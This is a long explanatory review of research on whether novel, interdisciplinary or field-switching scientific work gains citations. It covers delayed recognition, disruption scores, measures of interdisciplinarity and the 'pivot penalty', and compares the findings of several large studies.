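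Novel papers owed their eventual success to citations from outside their home field, meaning the subject categories of the journal they appeared in. Based only on citations from other fields, highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of reaching the top 1%. Based only on home-field citations, they lagged for the first six or seven years, then caught up but never moved ahead. Moderately novel papers were still about 10% behind on this measure after 15 years.

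These rankings compare each paper with others from its home field. A neuroscience paper can rank in the top 1% for foreign citations even if engineers cite it far less than leading engineering papers. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test, ranking all papers from 2001 by their citations from each subfield. Highly novel papers were again more likely to reach the top 1% in at least one foreign subfield, but moderately novel papers were not.

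### Why recognition is slow

Wang and colleagues offer two main explanations for the delay. Specialists may resist an approach that departs from the way their field works, and even sympathetic readers need time to learn a new approach and build on it. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations, since a paper gets few citations whether readers reject it or haven't yet understood it.

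Ideas also spread slowly between fields. For the first seven years, papers of every kind received more citations a year from their home field than from other fields, and after that they received more from other fields. Novel papers depend heavily on readers in other fields, so they would show some delay even if nobody resisted them. But their citations lagged in their home fields too, so slow spread between fields can't fully explain the delay.

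Publication in less prominent journals might be another cause. A journal's Impact Factor is roughly the average number of citations that its papers from the previous two years receive in the current year. Compared with otherwise similar papers, highly novel ones appeared in journals with Impact Factors about 17% lower. Editors who want a higher Impact Factor have a reason to reject papers whose citations will come late, though researchers may also not be submitting their novel papers to the leading journals.

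To test whether publication in weaker journals caused the delay, Wang and colleagues separated journals in the top tenth of their field by Impact Factor from the rest. The advantage of novel papers grew over time in both groups, so weaker journals don't fully explain the delay. The early disadvantage was mostly in the top journals, according to their coefficients, though they don't stress this. In those journals, highly novel papers had about 32% lower odds of reaching the top 1% over two years. In other journals they had no clear early disadvantage, and by the third year their odds were 67% higher. Perhaps conventional papers in leading journals attract attention so quickly that novel ones look slow by comparison.

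Publishing in a good journal doesn't guarantee quick success. Denk and Horstmann's paper took eight years to enter the top 1% in biology, even though it appeared in *PLOS Biology*, whose Impact Factor, as Wang and colleagues note, was in the top quarter for its field.

Wang and colleagues argue that quality alone does not explain why novel papers start slowly but succeed later, because poor quality would not account for the later success and high quality would not account for the slow start. This seems to rule out a simple difference in quality between novel papers and other papers, but a mixture of many weak novel papers and a few excellent ones could still produce part of the pattern.

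### Sleeping beauties

Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it goes almost unnoticed for years and then attracts a burst of citations. One early study found that only about 0.01% of papers fit this description. In *New directions in science emerge from disconnection and discord*, Lin, Evans and Wu (2022) contrast this with a 2015 study by Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini, who designed an index and found a clear pattern of delay in the top 0.1% of papers on it.

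Their index is based on a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its peak year. For each year in between, it subtracts the actual count from the line's value and divides the difference by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none). The index is the sum of these results. Suppose a paper has no citations in its first four years and 12 in the fifth. The line passes through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, so the differences are 3, 6 and 9, and the index is 18. A paper whose citations rose along the line would score 0. The index has no cut-off, so it can measure mild delays as well as the famous cases.

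Lin and colleagues found that papers with more atypical combinations tend to score higher on this index, but the correlation was only 0.08. Novel papers take longer to gain recognition on average, usually by a few years, but most are not sleeping beauties.

In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied concepts instead of journals and also found a delay, but only for certain new combinations. They built a network in which two concepts become linked when a paper first combines them. Sometimes a new link completes a ring of concepts and leaves a hole in the middle, where further links are missing. Leonard Adleman created such a hole in 1994 when he used DNA molecules to solve a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once. Earlier research had connected DNA computation to such puzzles only indirectly, through DNA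 sequencing, image processing and logic circuits, so his direct link completed a ring. In 1997 other researchers began to fill the hole by simulating logic circuits on a DNA computer.

Papers that opened a gap like this made up only 0.84% of the total. They received fewer citations than others in their first five years but more over 20 years. More than a quarter of papers introduced a new pair of concepts without opening a gap. In the main analysis, these were no more likely to reach the top 1% than papers with no new pair, though Kedrick and colleagues found an advantage for them in some other databases. This category may be too broad to identify the papers that Wang and colleagues would call highly novel.

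In *Knowledge Independence Breeds Disruption but Limits Recognition*, Yu, Rahwan and Jia (2025) checked whether the works in a paper's reference list cite one another, rather than using journals or concepts. They did this for 53.8 million papers. If 15 of 20 references cite none of the others, the paper's independence score is (15 − 5) / 20, or 0.5. Papers with higher scores received fewer citations, but this disadvantage shrank as the papers aged. Yu and colleagues suggest that knowledge spreads more easily when its sources are already connected, which would fit the explanation that readers need time to absorb new combinations.

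### Do novel papers change the direction of a field?

A paper can collect many citations without changing what later researchers build on. The disruption index tries to capture this change by asking whether later authors who cite a paper still bother to cite its sources:

*D* = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*)

Here *a* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *b* is the number that cite both, and *c* is the number that cite only the references. If *a* is 30, *b* is 10 and *c* is 60, *D* is 0.2. A positive score suggests that the paper is replacing its sources, and a negative score suggests that it is adding to them.

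Lin and colleagues found that 61% of highly atypical papers were disruptive, compared with 36% of conventional ones. They counted a paper as highly atypical only if its median z-score was below zero, which means at least half of its pairs were atypical. Only 2.3% of papers qualified. Across all papers, the correlation between atypicality and disruption was 0.05.

Disruption also takes a long time to show. Among papers from 1970, the index typically took ten years to reach 80% of its final value. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scored 0.2 in its first year, nearly 0.8 after ten years and 0.96 by 2018. David Baltimore's 1970 paper on copying RNA into DNA, which also led to a Nobel Prize, settled near −0.45 within five years. Part of the delay comes from how the index works, because early readers tend to cite a paper along with its predecessors, while later ones are more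 likely to cite the paper alone.

Two of the same researchers have since reported the opposite result. *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) examined 41 million papers and found that those with more atypical combinations were less disruptive, in every broad research area and for teams of every size. It measured atypicality by the 10th percentile of the z-scores, the basis for tail novelty, instead of the median. In their other 2025 paper, Li and colleagues say that the earlier result depended on that choice. Both results could be right if disruption comes from papers built mostly on unusual pairs, rather than from the much larger number that add a few unusual sources to a familiar list. That larger group includes the papers that Uzzi and colleagues found most likely to become hits.

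Li and colleagues argue that combining distant ideas rarely replaces either of them, just as a microwave oven with a built-in television would replace neither appliance. Their main counterexample to the theory of recombination is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which has a disruption score of 0.71 even though its seven references were standard works of mathematics and logic.

They also compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. Versions with more atypical references were less disruptive, which suggests the pattern isn't just a difference between kinds of researcher. But revisions often add references, and in one of their examples the list grew from 11 to 47. When the list is longer, later papers have more sources they might also cite, which lowers the index whether or not the additions are unusual.

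Li and colleagues also found that the most atypical papers attracted attention sooner, and lost it sooner, than the most disruptive ones. This fits poorly with the idea that novel work is slow to gain recognition, and the choice of measure may again be the reason. When Wang and colleagues tested atypicality, it was associated with fewer early hits in one version of the analysis and more in another. Delayed recognition is well supported for papers with many first-time combinations but uncertain for papers with atypical ones.

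### Projects that never became papers

All of these studies begin with published papers, so failed experiments and unpublished results aren't in the data. The "failures" in the bottom tenth are projects whose findings were published in a journal but attracted few readers.

This probably makes novel research look safer than it is. Projects that combine unfamiliar methods have more ways to go wrong, and if reviewers are harder on novel work, more of it will go unpublished. The novel papers that do appear may then be better than the typical novel project, which would make the hit rate of novel research look too high as well.

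A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 90 of every 100 conventional projects lead to a paper, and that each paper has a 0.9% chance of reaching the top 1%. If a paper from a novel project has a 1.4% chance, but fewer than 58 of every 100 novel projects lead to a paper, then a novel project is less likely than a conventional one to produce a top paper, even though a novel paper is more likely to be one. These publication rates are illustrative, and the real ones could be closer together or further apart. Counting the missing failures would also not be enough to work out their cost, because a team may abandon a hopeless project after a few weeks, while a project that ends in an unread paper has usually spent its whole budget.

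## Does crossing disciplines have the same effect?

The effect is only partly the same. Like novel papers, interdisciplinary papers tend to gain recognition slowly, but there is less evidence that they fail more often. Studies disagree about whether combining very distant fields leads to higher impact. Much of the confusion comes from treating interdisciplinarity as a single quantity when it has at least three parts.

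### How many fields, how evenly and how far apart

Researchers usually measure a paper's interdisciplinarity by sorting its references into fields. Variety is the number of fields, balance is how evenly the references are spread across them, and disparity is how different the fields are.

Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D’Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, give each part its own formula. Variety is a simple count, *n*. If *p* is a field's share of the references, then

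balance = −(sum of *p* × ln *p*) / ln *n*

This equals 1 when every field has the same share and approaches 0 when one field has nearly all the references. Disparity is the average distance between pairs of fields in the list, where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their citing patterns. Here are two invented lists of 20 references, with invented distances.

| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
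| References | 17 cell biology, 1 biochemistry, 1 genetics, 1 biophysics | 10 cell biology, 10 electrical engineering |
| Variety | 4 | 2 |
| Balance | 0.42 | 1 |
| Disparity | 0.3 | 0.9 |

List A draws on twice as many fields as list B, but list B's fields are more evenly represented and much further apart. Many studies combine all three parts in one number, the Rao–Stirling index. It multiplies the shares of each pair of fields by the distance between them and adds up the results, which gives 0.08 for list A and 0.45 for list B. By this measure, B is more than five times as interdisciplinary as A, but the index alone doesn't show whether B's citations had more to do with evenness or with distance. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found no relationship between the index and citations, even though each of the three parts was related to citations.

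### A home field and a few visits elsewhere

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, examined 646,669 articles from 2001. They compared papers from the same journal with the same numbers of authors, pages and references, and counted citations over 13 years. For each standard deviation increase, citations were 1.5% higher for variety, 2.5% lower for balance and 5.8% higher for disparity. The gains from variety grew as variety increased, while the gains from disparity shrank as disparity increased. If disparity ever starts to reduce citations, it would do so at about six standard deviations above the average, which is higher than any paper in the data.

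Yegros-Yegros and colleagues counted five years of citations to 62,408 papers from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and a branch of physics. They also found that citations rose with variety and fell with balance. But in their data citations fell with disparity too, although the drop was less than a third the size of the gain from variety when both are measured in standard deviations.

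They report that each part helps up to a point and then does harm. Their coefficients imply a turning point for variety at around 18 fields, while the average paper cited eight or nine, so most authors could have cited more fields without harm. The turning point for disparity was about two standard deviations below the average, so nearly all papers were already past it.

The results of both studies therefore favour papers with a clear main field and a few references to several other fields. Similarly, the papers that did best in the study by Uzzi and colleagues had mostly conventional reference lists with a few unusual pairs.

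The evidence against balance is weaker than it looks. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel did not measure the three parts directly but derived scores from seven existing indicators using factor analysis, a technique that finds a few underlying scores to account for many overlapping ones. Their "balance" score falls when a paper cites more fields, so some of the apparent penalty for balance may reflect a benefit from variety. A direct measure of evenness was clearly related to citations only when they did not account for the length of the reference list. When they tested all three scores together, only disparity had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance.

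### Are distant fields worth combining?

The strongest evidence that combining distant disciplines is associated with higher impact comes from *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* (Larivière, Haustein and Börner, 2015). They assigned references from 9.2 million papers to 554 subdisciplines on a map of science and recorded every pair of subdisciplines that appeared in the same reference list. A paper citing ophthalmology, astrophysics and zoology contributes three pairs, however many references it has to each. For every pair, they compared the citations received by papers containing it with the average for all papers that cited either subdiscipline.

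They then sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance on the map. Papers with the closest pairs received 1.26 times the expected citations on average, and papers with the most distant pairs received 1.72 times. The median rose less, from 1.20 to 1.50, and hardly changed across the four most distant groups. A few extreme pairs account for much of the later rise in the average. For example, papers that cited research on both thoracic surgery and air quality received 27.2 times as many citations as usual for papers citing thoracic surgery research.

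This method gives extra weight to papers with broad reference lists. A paper that cites five subdisciplines contributes 10 pairs, while one that cites 20 contributes 190. Broad papers were also cited more often. Papers citing a single subdiscipline received 0.66 times the average number of citations for their field, and only those citing five or more beat the average. Together, these patterns help to explain how the typical pair could score well above 1. They may also explain some of the apparent benefit of distance, because a long, broad list is more likely to include a distant pair. Larivière and colleagues did not adjust for the length of the list or the number of authors. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point out that distance was also associated with slightly more citations in their own data until they adjusted for other features of the papers.

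The two studies also count different things as distant. Larivière and colleagues would record a distant pair if list A had one reference to anthropology, just as they would for a paper split evenly between biology and anthropology. Their result is compatible with a benefit from a few distant references, but provides little evidence about papers split evenly between two fields.

Citing habits also differ between fields. Larivière and Gingras (2009), in *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and scientific impact*, found that physics papers citing more biomedical research were more likely to be cited in biomedical research, where papers typically attract many citations. Crossing into such a field can raise a paper's citation count even if the combination is no better than work within physics. This fits the later finding that distant pairs had about twice the relative citation rate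 of close ones in the humanities, but no advantage in the medical specialties.

None of this explains why Yegros-Yegros and colleagues disagree with Wang, Thijs and Glänzel, who did adjust for the length of the list. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the factor analysis. That criticism is fair for balance, but the factor analysis is unlikely to explain the disagreement about disparity. The disparity score was almost identical to the average distance between fields, which was also associated with more citations when tested directly.

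The citation window is a more plausible explanation. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel found that over three years, disparity lowered citations by about 2.4% per standard deviation and variety lowered them by 1.3%. Both effects had reversed by year 13. A five-year count could easily be too early to show the reversal for disparity. Comparing papers within the same journal could also hide a penalty. If papers that join distant fields have to settle for weaker journals, they could be cited well for those journals but poorly for their field.

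### A slower start

The delay also appears in a much larger set of papers. *Delayed Impact of Interdisciplinary Research* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) divided articles published before 2007 into three equal groups by their Rao–Stirling scores and tracked each group's average citations for ten years. Citations peaked after three years for the least interdisciplinary group, five for the middle one and seven for the most interdisciplinary.

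The gap between individual papers is smaller. The most interdisciplinary 5% took an average of 8.6 years to peak, compared with 7.1 years for the least interdisciplinary 5%. After adjusting for features such as field, team size and the authors' reputations, Zhang and colleagues found that highly interdisciplinary papers took 8.6% longer than others, or well under a year. These figures exclude the 30% of papers that had no citations or no clear peak.

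A few papers take far longer to gain attention. In 1976 Price published a mathematical theory of why papers that already have many citations attract still more. It drew on statistics, applied mathematics and library science, and was among the most interdisciplinary 1% of that year's papers. It received little attention for 20 years, but attention rose sharply after 2000, probably because researchers in the new field of network science had a use for it.

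Part of this delay seems to come from unusual combinations. Interdisciplinary papers tended to be less conventional by the measure of Uzzi and colleagues, and the link between interdisciplinarity and delay weakened but did not disappear when Zhang and colleagues adjusted for conventionality. Interdisciplinary work therefore seems to gain recognition slowly even when its combinations are familiar, though less slowly than when they are unusual.

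### Differences between disciplines

Even after ten years, interdisciplinary papers do not have a citation advantage in every field. In *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied 1.05 million articles from 2005 in 11 fields. They matched each interdisciplinary paper with a similar single-discipline paper, based on features such as team size, journal and number of references. The interdisciplinary papers had more citations overall, but not in physics or chemistry, where single-discipline papers were often cited more.

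Xu and colleagues suggest that interdisciplinary work is harder where it is rare. Interdisciplinary papers in mathematics and chemistry needed a broader base of knowledge to be cited as often as other papers, while those in psychology and biology did well even with shorter reference lists. Slow recognition probably does not fully explain the poor results in physics, because Zhang and colleagues found an even longer delay in biology.

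Liu and Rong (2026), in *Beyond citation-based metrics*, measured interdisciplinarity from abstracts rather than reference lists. They used a language model to compare the abstracts of 121,194 papers with the typical abstract in each of 19 disciplines, and counted a paper as more interdisciplinary if its abstract resembled those of other disciplines. Such papers had more citations, mainly when the other disciplines were distant, and the effect differed sharply between disciplines.

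This is weak support for distance, for two reasons. The papers averaged 370 citations each, so the sample is mostly successes and can't show how often distant work fails. And when Liu and Rong added two standard measures based on references, the effect of their own measure became negative, though not statistically significant at the usual level.

Some large studies that seem relevant are not about interdisciplinarity. James, Rodriguez and Miller (2025) report in *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* that papers with a more diverse base of knowledge receive more citations in every field. They measured diversity by the number of references, so a paper with 60 references to cell biology would count as more diverse than either list in the table above.

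### What it costs researchers

Interdisciplinary researchers may finish fewer papers, an effect that studies of individual papers miss. *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015) followed the careers of 854 scientists at American research centres with ties to industry. A scientist at the 80th percentile of interdisciplinarity published 24 papers and received 297 citations, compared with 26 papers and 253 citations for one at the 20th percentile. That gain in citations leaves out the effect of publishing less. When the study included this effect, the overall relationship between interdisciplinarity and citations became slightly negative.

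Less productive people choosing interdisciplinary work is probably not the only reason for the loss of output, because the same scientists published less in the years when their work was more interdisciplinary. The distance between fields seems to slow them down. Scientists who cited many fields, regardless of how far apart those fields were, published more papers than others. So did scientists who worked in several disciplines but kept each paper within one. Scientists published less when they combined distant fields in a single paper, though the drop was smaller for people who had worked together before.

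Leahey and colleagues found little sign that peer review was the cause. Among 711 articles in two journals, the more interdisciplinary ones did not spend longer under review. That comparison excludes rejected papers, but among working papers by the same scientists, those eventually published in journals were slightly more interdisciplinary than those that were not. Grants may be different, since *Evaluating interdisciplinary research* (2025) cites evidence that interdisciplinary researchers are less successful at winning them.

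Young researchers have less time to wait for citations. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* (Unger, Erhard and colleagues, 2022) covers 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists who earned doctorates in the United States between 2008 and 2012. It counts three years of citations to each paper they published in the next six years. It measures variety, balance and disparity from the subjects of the journals they published in, rather than from their references. Its novelty score is higher for people whose papers joined subjects that others seldom combined.

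The table shows the approximate change in a researcher's citations for an increase of one standard deviation in each measure, after adjusting for the number of papers and the other measures.

| | Physicists | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | +8% | +51% |
| Balance | −29% | −28% |
| Disparity | no clear effect | −10% |
| Novelty | +9% | +3% |

Variety helped psychologists much more than physicists, so the results are more mixed than Unger and colleagues' summary, which describes interdisciplinarity as a benefit in physics and a cost in psychology. The figures for variety are also fragile, because they changed when the researchers defined an early career differently and because people who publish more papers inevitably cover more subjects. The penalty for balance is similar in both disciplines, which suggests that young researchers do better with one main subject. But it may also arise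 because someone with only two or three papers can easily have them spread evenly.

The small reward for novelty is surprising because novel papers usually gain recognition slowly. One possible reason is that Unger and colleagues included only people who published at least two papers after their dissertation. Their data would therefore exclude a young physicist who left research after an unusual project produced nothing.

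### Do interdisciplinary papers fail more often?

Leahey and colleagues describe interdisciplinary research as high-risk and high-reward. They split each scientist's papers into two halves, and the standard deviation of citations was 30.4 for the more interdisciplinary half and 24.2 for the less interdisciplinary half. Comparing papers by the same person is a good way to rule out differences in talent. But the interdisciplinary papers also had more citations on average, and groups with higher averages usually vary more, so the wider spread doesn't necessarily mean more failures.

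The other studies provide little evidence on whether crossing disciplines makes research riskier. Larivière and colleagues found that citation rates varied more among distant pairs than among close ones, but each rate is an average over at least 30 papers, so it doesn't show how often individual papers failed. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest that joining distant fields produces a few great successes and many failures, but they estimated average citations, which could fall without any increase in risk.

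The clearest evidence of extra failures is still Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's finding that papers with many first-time combinations were more likely than others to fall in the bottom tenth. That finding can't be assumed to hold for interdisciplinary work in general, because researchers in distant fields can have a long history of working together. In the study by Unger and colleagues, physicists and psychologists who worked across more distant subjects tended to have lower novelty scores than others in their own discipline.

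## Do outsiders make the successful combinations?

Two large studies seem to give opposite answers. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) found that papers were far more likely to become hits when researchers published outside their usual field. *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely they were to produce a hit. Both results could be right, because the studies measure distance differently, but the penalty for moving away has passed stricter tests than the advantage for outsiders.

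### Predicting next year's combinations

Shi and Evans call a combination surprising if a model trained on earlier papers gave it a low probability. They studied 19.9 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and 6.5 million US patents. The model represents each paper as two sets: its keywords, which show what the research is about, and the journals it cites, which show where its ideas came from. It scores each set as a whole, whereas Uzzi and colleagues scored journals in pairs.

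The model describes each keyword's position by its shares in a number of hidden dimensions, which turn out to resemble research fields. The shares add up to 1. If there were only two dimensions, neuroscience and engineering, "synapse" might have shares of 0.9 and 0.1, "axon" 0.8 and 0.2, and "diamond knife" 0.1 and 0.9. The proximity of a set of keywords is the probability that they all belong to the same dimension. For "synapse" and "axon" it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.74. For "synapse" and "diamond knife" it is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18.

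Scientists also use some keywords much more than others, so each one has a popularity score too. Multiplying these together gives the number of papers that should contain the combination:

expected papers = proximity × product of the keywords' popularity scores

A computer adjusts the shares and popularity scores until the combinations in real papers come out as likely and random ones as unlikely. The positions can drift from year to year as fields change, and the latest ones give the forecast for the following year. The surprise score uses proximity alone, so a combination doesn't count as surprising just because its parts are obscure:

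surprise = −log(proximity)

With natural logarithms, "synapse" and "axon" score 0.30, while "synapse" and "diamond knife" score 1.71. The cited journals go through the same steps separately.

To check the model, Shi and Evans compared keyword combinations from real biomedical papers with random combinations of the same size. The model rated the real combination as more likely 98% of the time. This test is fairly easy because most random sets of keywords are nonsense, and Shi and Evans acknowledge that passing it is not the same as predicting which papers will appear.

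They then ranked about ten million biomedical papers published by 2000, and counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 10% by citations for its year. Papers with the most surprising keywords were about twice as likely as a random paper to be hits, and those with the most surprising cited journals were about four times as likely. Papers at the top of both rankings were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were hits.

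Very few papers are in that last group. Shi and Evans divided each ranking into thirtieths and found almost no correlation between the two kinds of surprise. *The Innovation Recognition Paradox* (2026), which later applied the model, also found none. Only about one paper in 900 would therefore be in the top thirtieth of both rankings. Even if half of these papers were hits, they would make up less than 1% of all hits.

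One of them, with more than 16,000 citations, is a 1985 paper on Fura-2, a fluorescent dye that binds to calcium. A famous 1997 paper on BLAST, a program for searching DNA and protein databases, scores in the 97th percentile for its cited journals but only the 15th for its keywords. This is because it introduced a widely useful tool rather than a surprising biological finding.

The scoring method could inflate these results. Adding an item to a set can lower the set's proximity but never raise it, so longer lists tend to look more surprising. "Synapse", "axon" and "diamond knife" together score 2.41, higher than any pair of them. Papers that cite many journals also tend to receive more citations, whether or not the combination is unusual.

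### Publishing far from home

Surprising work could come from people with unusual careers, from teams with mixed backgrounds, or from scientists who take what they know to a new audience. Shi and Evans measured all three. They scored careers by the combination of journals a scientist had published in, and teams by the pooled journals of all their members. They called the third possibility an expedition and measured it as the average distance between the journals the authors had published in and the journal that published the new paper.

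The chance of a hit rose gradually as careers and teams became more surprising, and much faster as expeditions became longer. Biomedical papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but long expeditions had no clear advantage in patents. Shi and Evans conclude that the biggest successes tend to come when scientists bring an unfamiliar approach to a problem that their new audience already knows.

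However, a paper can count as a long expedition without reaching a distant audience. Shi and Evans calculate the distance between two journals by multiplying the journals' shares in each dimension, adding the products and subtracting the total from 1. If a general journal such as *Nature* had equal shares in ten dimensions, it would be 0.9 away from every other journal, including specialist ones with many of the same readers. A neuroscientist who published in *Nature* would seem to have made a long expedition, and papers in *Nature* get a lot of citations whatever their authors' field. General journals may therefore exaggerate the reward for expeditions, just as they may distort tail novelty.

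### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues compared the journals that a paper cites with those that its author had cited in the previous three years. Their measure, the pivot, is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if the lists have no journals in common. For a paper with several authors, they averaged the authors' pivots.

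Their examples are three researchers who published on COVID-19 in 2020. One had studied bat viruses and a coronavirus found in camels, then worked on isolating the new coronavirus, a pivot of 0.18. Another moved from vaccines and immunity for HIV and influenza to a COVID-19 vaccine, a pivot of 0.51. The third had worked on the mathematics of crime patterns and networks, then turned to forecasting the pandemic's spread, a pivot of 0.95.

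The study covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and counted a paper as a hit if it was in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest.

Hill and colleagues found that large pivots were more common only at the bottom of the citation ranking. Papers in the least-cited tenth were almost twice as likely to have a very large pivot as a very small one. Small pivots were about three times as common as large ones in the top 10%, and about seven times as common in the top 0.1%. Large pivots therefore don't fit the high-risk, high-impact pattern that Wang and colleagues found for highly novel papers, which were more common at both ends of the ranking.

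The penalty appeared in 93.5% of the 153 fields with enough papers to test. The exceptions contain only 0.18% of papers, and the three largest are in computing. Databases often treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so a computer scientist who publishes at the same conference every year can appear to keep moving away from earlier work. Patents further from their inventors' earlier work also received fewer citations, and the stock market valued them less.

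Research on specialization supports the same conclusion. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same biomedical researchers at different times. An increase of one standard deviation in specialization was associated with about 26% more citations per paper. The gain was smaller for more experienced researchers, but greater specialization was never associated with fewer citations.

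### Novel without being conventional

Large pivots did produce unusual combinations. Between 49% and 58% of papers with large pivots had tail novelty, compared with 31% of papers with the smallest pivots. But only 27% to 30% of the large-pivot papers had high median conventionality, compared with 79% of the smallest-pivot papers. Researchers who moved far from their earlier work tended to draw on unusual sources without the familiar base that most hits have.

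This could explain only a small part of the penalty. In the data that Uzzi and colleagues used, tail novelty was associated with a hit rate about 3.3 percentage points higher, and high conventionality with one about 3.8 points higher. Applying those differences to the two groups predicts a hit rate of about 6.1% for small pivots and 4.9% for large ones, a gap of 1.2 points. The actual gap was 5.2 points.

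Hill and colleagues found the same in their own regressions. Among 2010 papers of middling conventionality, a pivot of 1 rather than 0 went with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a hit. Adjusting for novelty and conventionality barely changed that figure. An outsider therefore can't expect to escape the penalty by adding some standard references.

### Pushed and pulled into new topics

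People who change subject may differ from those who stay. Perhaps their earlier work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for researchers who had an outside reason to move, and found them after retractions. When a journal retracts a paper, people who were building on it may have to find something else to work on.

They identified 13,455 retracted papers and 164,988 researchers who had cited one of them before its retraction, excluding the papers' own authors. The comparison group had cited other papers from the same journals and years, and had similar publication records. After the retraction, the affected researchers' pivots rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 who had relied more on the retracted work, citing a retracted paper more than once, pivots rose by 0.037 and the hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage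 points.

This is the best evidence that moving causes the loss, but it probably overstates the effect. If pivots caused the whole decline, moving an extra 0.1 along the scale would lead to a loss of 1.6 to 1.9 points. When Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same researcher, the same move was associated with a drop of only 0.4 to 0.5 points. Forced moves may be worse than chosen ones. A retraction can also do damage without any pivot, by wasting years of work or making readers wary of the whole topic.

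A smaller test shows how serious this problem could be. In 2015 a group of psychologists reported that 64 of the 100 studies they had tried to replicate failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues followed 843 researchers who had repeatedly cited the failed studies. Their pivots rose by only 0.014, yet their hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. If the pivots caused the whole fall, going from a pivot of 0 to 1 would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points, which is impossible. The estimate is very imprecise, so the result may be due to chance, but it would also make sense if the failed replications hurt researchers who did not pivot.

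The pandemic pulled researchers towards a new topic instead of pushing them away from an old one. Papers from 2020 were too recent to judge by citations, so Hill and colleagues judged them by how often the same journal had published hits over the previous 20 years. Larger pivots again went with worse results, both among COVID-19 papers and among others. The penalty remained after Hill and colleagues adjusted for researchers' career stage and previous impact, team size, new co-authors and funding.

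Among COVID-19 papers, larger pivots went with worse results in only 59.5% of fields, compared with 89.5% for other papers from 2020. Some fields had few papers on the disease, so their results are noisy. The size of a pivot may also matter less when a problem is so new that nobody has had time to become an expert on it.

### Objections to the penalty

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, commissioned one review of an earlier version of *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2025). Kao and Reinstein (2025) report in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* that the evaluator praised the data and the breadth of the work but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting very far. The evaluator also raised the concerns that the penalty might reflect the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer, and that it might have been better to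 measure distance by field than by journal.

The choice to classify references by journal seems to matter least. When Hill and colleagues sorted references into 154 fields instead of about 40,000 journals, most pivots looked smaller, but the penalty for pivoting remained.

Delayed recognition is also unlikely to explain the penalty, at least for citations. The penalty was similar in citation counts over two, five and ten years. Papers with many first-time combinations overtook ordinary ones after about four years, and a ten-year count would have captured a similar delay. It would miss papers that go largely unnoticed for more than a decade before being widely cited.

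Journals' preferences probably explain some of the penalty. Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same author in the same journal, which removes differences in where large and small pivots get published. The penalty was about a quarter smaller than when they compared the same author's papers across all journals. The rest can't come from editors sending unfamiliar work to weaker journals.

The hit rate of the original papers still leaves out some possible benefits. A researcher may learn something from a poorly cited paper that leads to a better one, and a newcomer to a field may introduce a method that its existing members later use more successfully.

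A simple explanation for the penalty is that people know less about subjects that are new to them, as Jones's argument about the burden of knowledge would suggest. An opinion column in Undark (2025) instead blames the incentives of modern science. Those incentives may well discourage researchers from switching subjects, but academic publishing can't explain why investors also valued patents less when the inventors had switched.

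There is also evidence that established researchers keep outsiders away. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) cites research by Azoulay and colleagues finding that new approaches multiply in a field after established scientists die, usually brought by young scientists or people from other fields. This would not happen if outsiders had nothing to contribute. The two explanations are compatible, since a field can be both hard to learn and unwelcoming.

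### Can both studies be right?

The table sets out the main differences between the study that favours outsiders and the one that doesn't.

| | Shi and Evans | Hill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the main result | About 10 million in biomedicine | 25.8 million in all fields |
| Distance measured | From the journals where the authors have published to the journal that published the paper | From the journals the authors used to cite to the journals the paper cites |
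| Definition of a hit | Top 10% for the year | Top 5% for the field and year |
| Result for the greatest distances | 3.5 times the average hit rate | Less than half the average hit rate |

The two findings may be compatible because they measure distance differently. A physicist who applies a familiar technique to a problem in biology, cites mostly the physics literature and publishes in a biology journal has made a long expedition but a small pivot. A biologist who takes up an unfamiliar branch of physics, cites physicists and publishes in the usual biology journal has made a large pivot but hardly any expedition. Researchers may do well when they apply their expertise in a new field, and badly when they work outside their expertise. Calculating both distances for the same papers would test this directly.

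The different definitions of a hit probably matter too. Shi and Evans ranked each biomedical paper against all biomedical papers from the same year, although some areas of biomedicine attract far more citations than others. A scientist who moved into a heavily cited area could therefore produce a "hit" that was ordinary for that area. Hill and colleagues compared each paper with others in its field, which removes most of this advantage.

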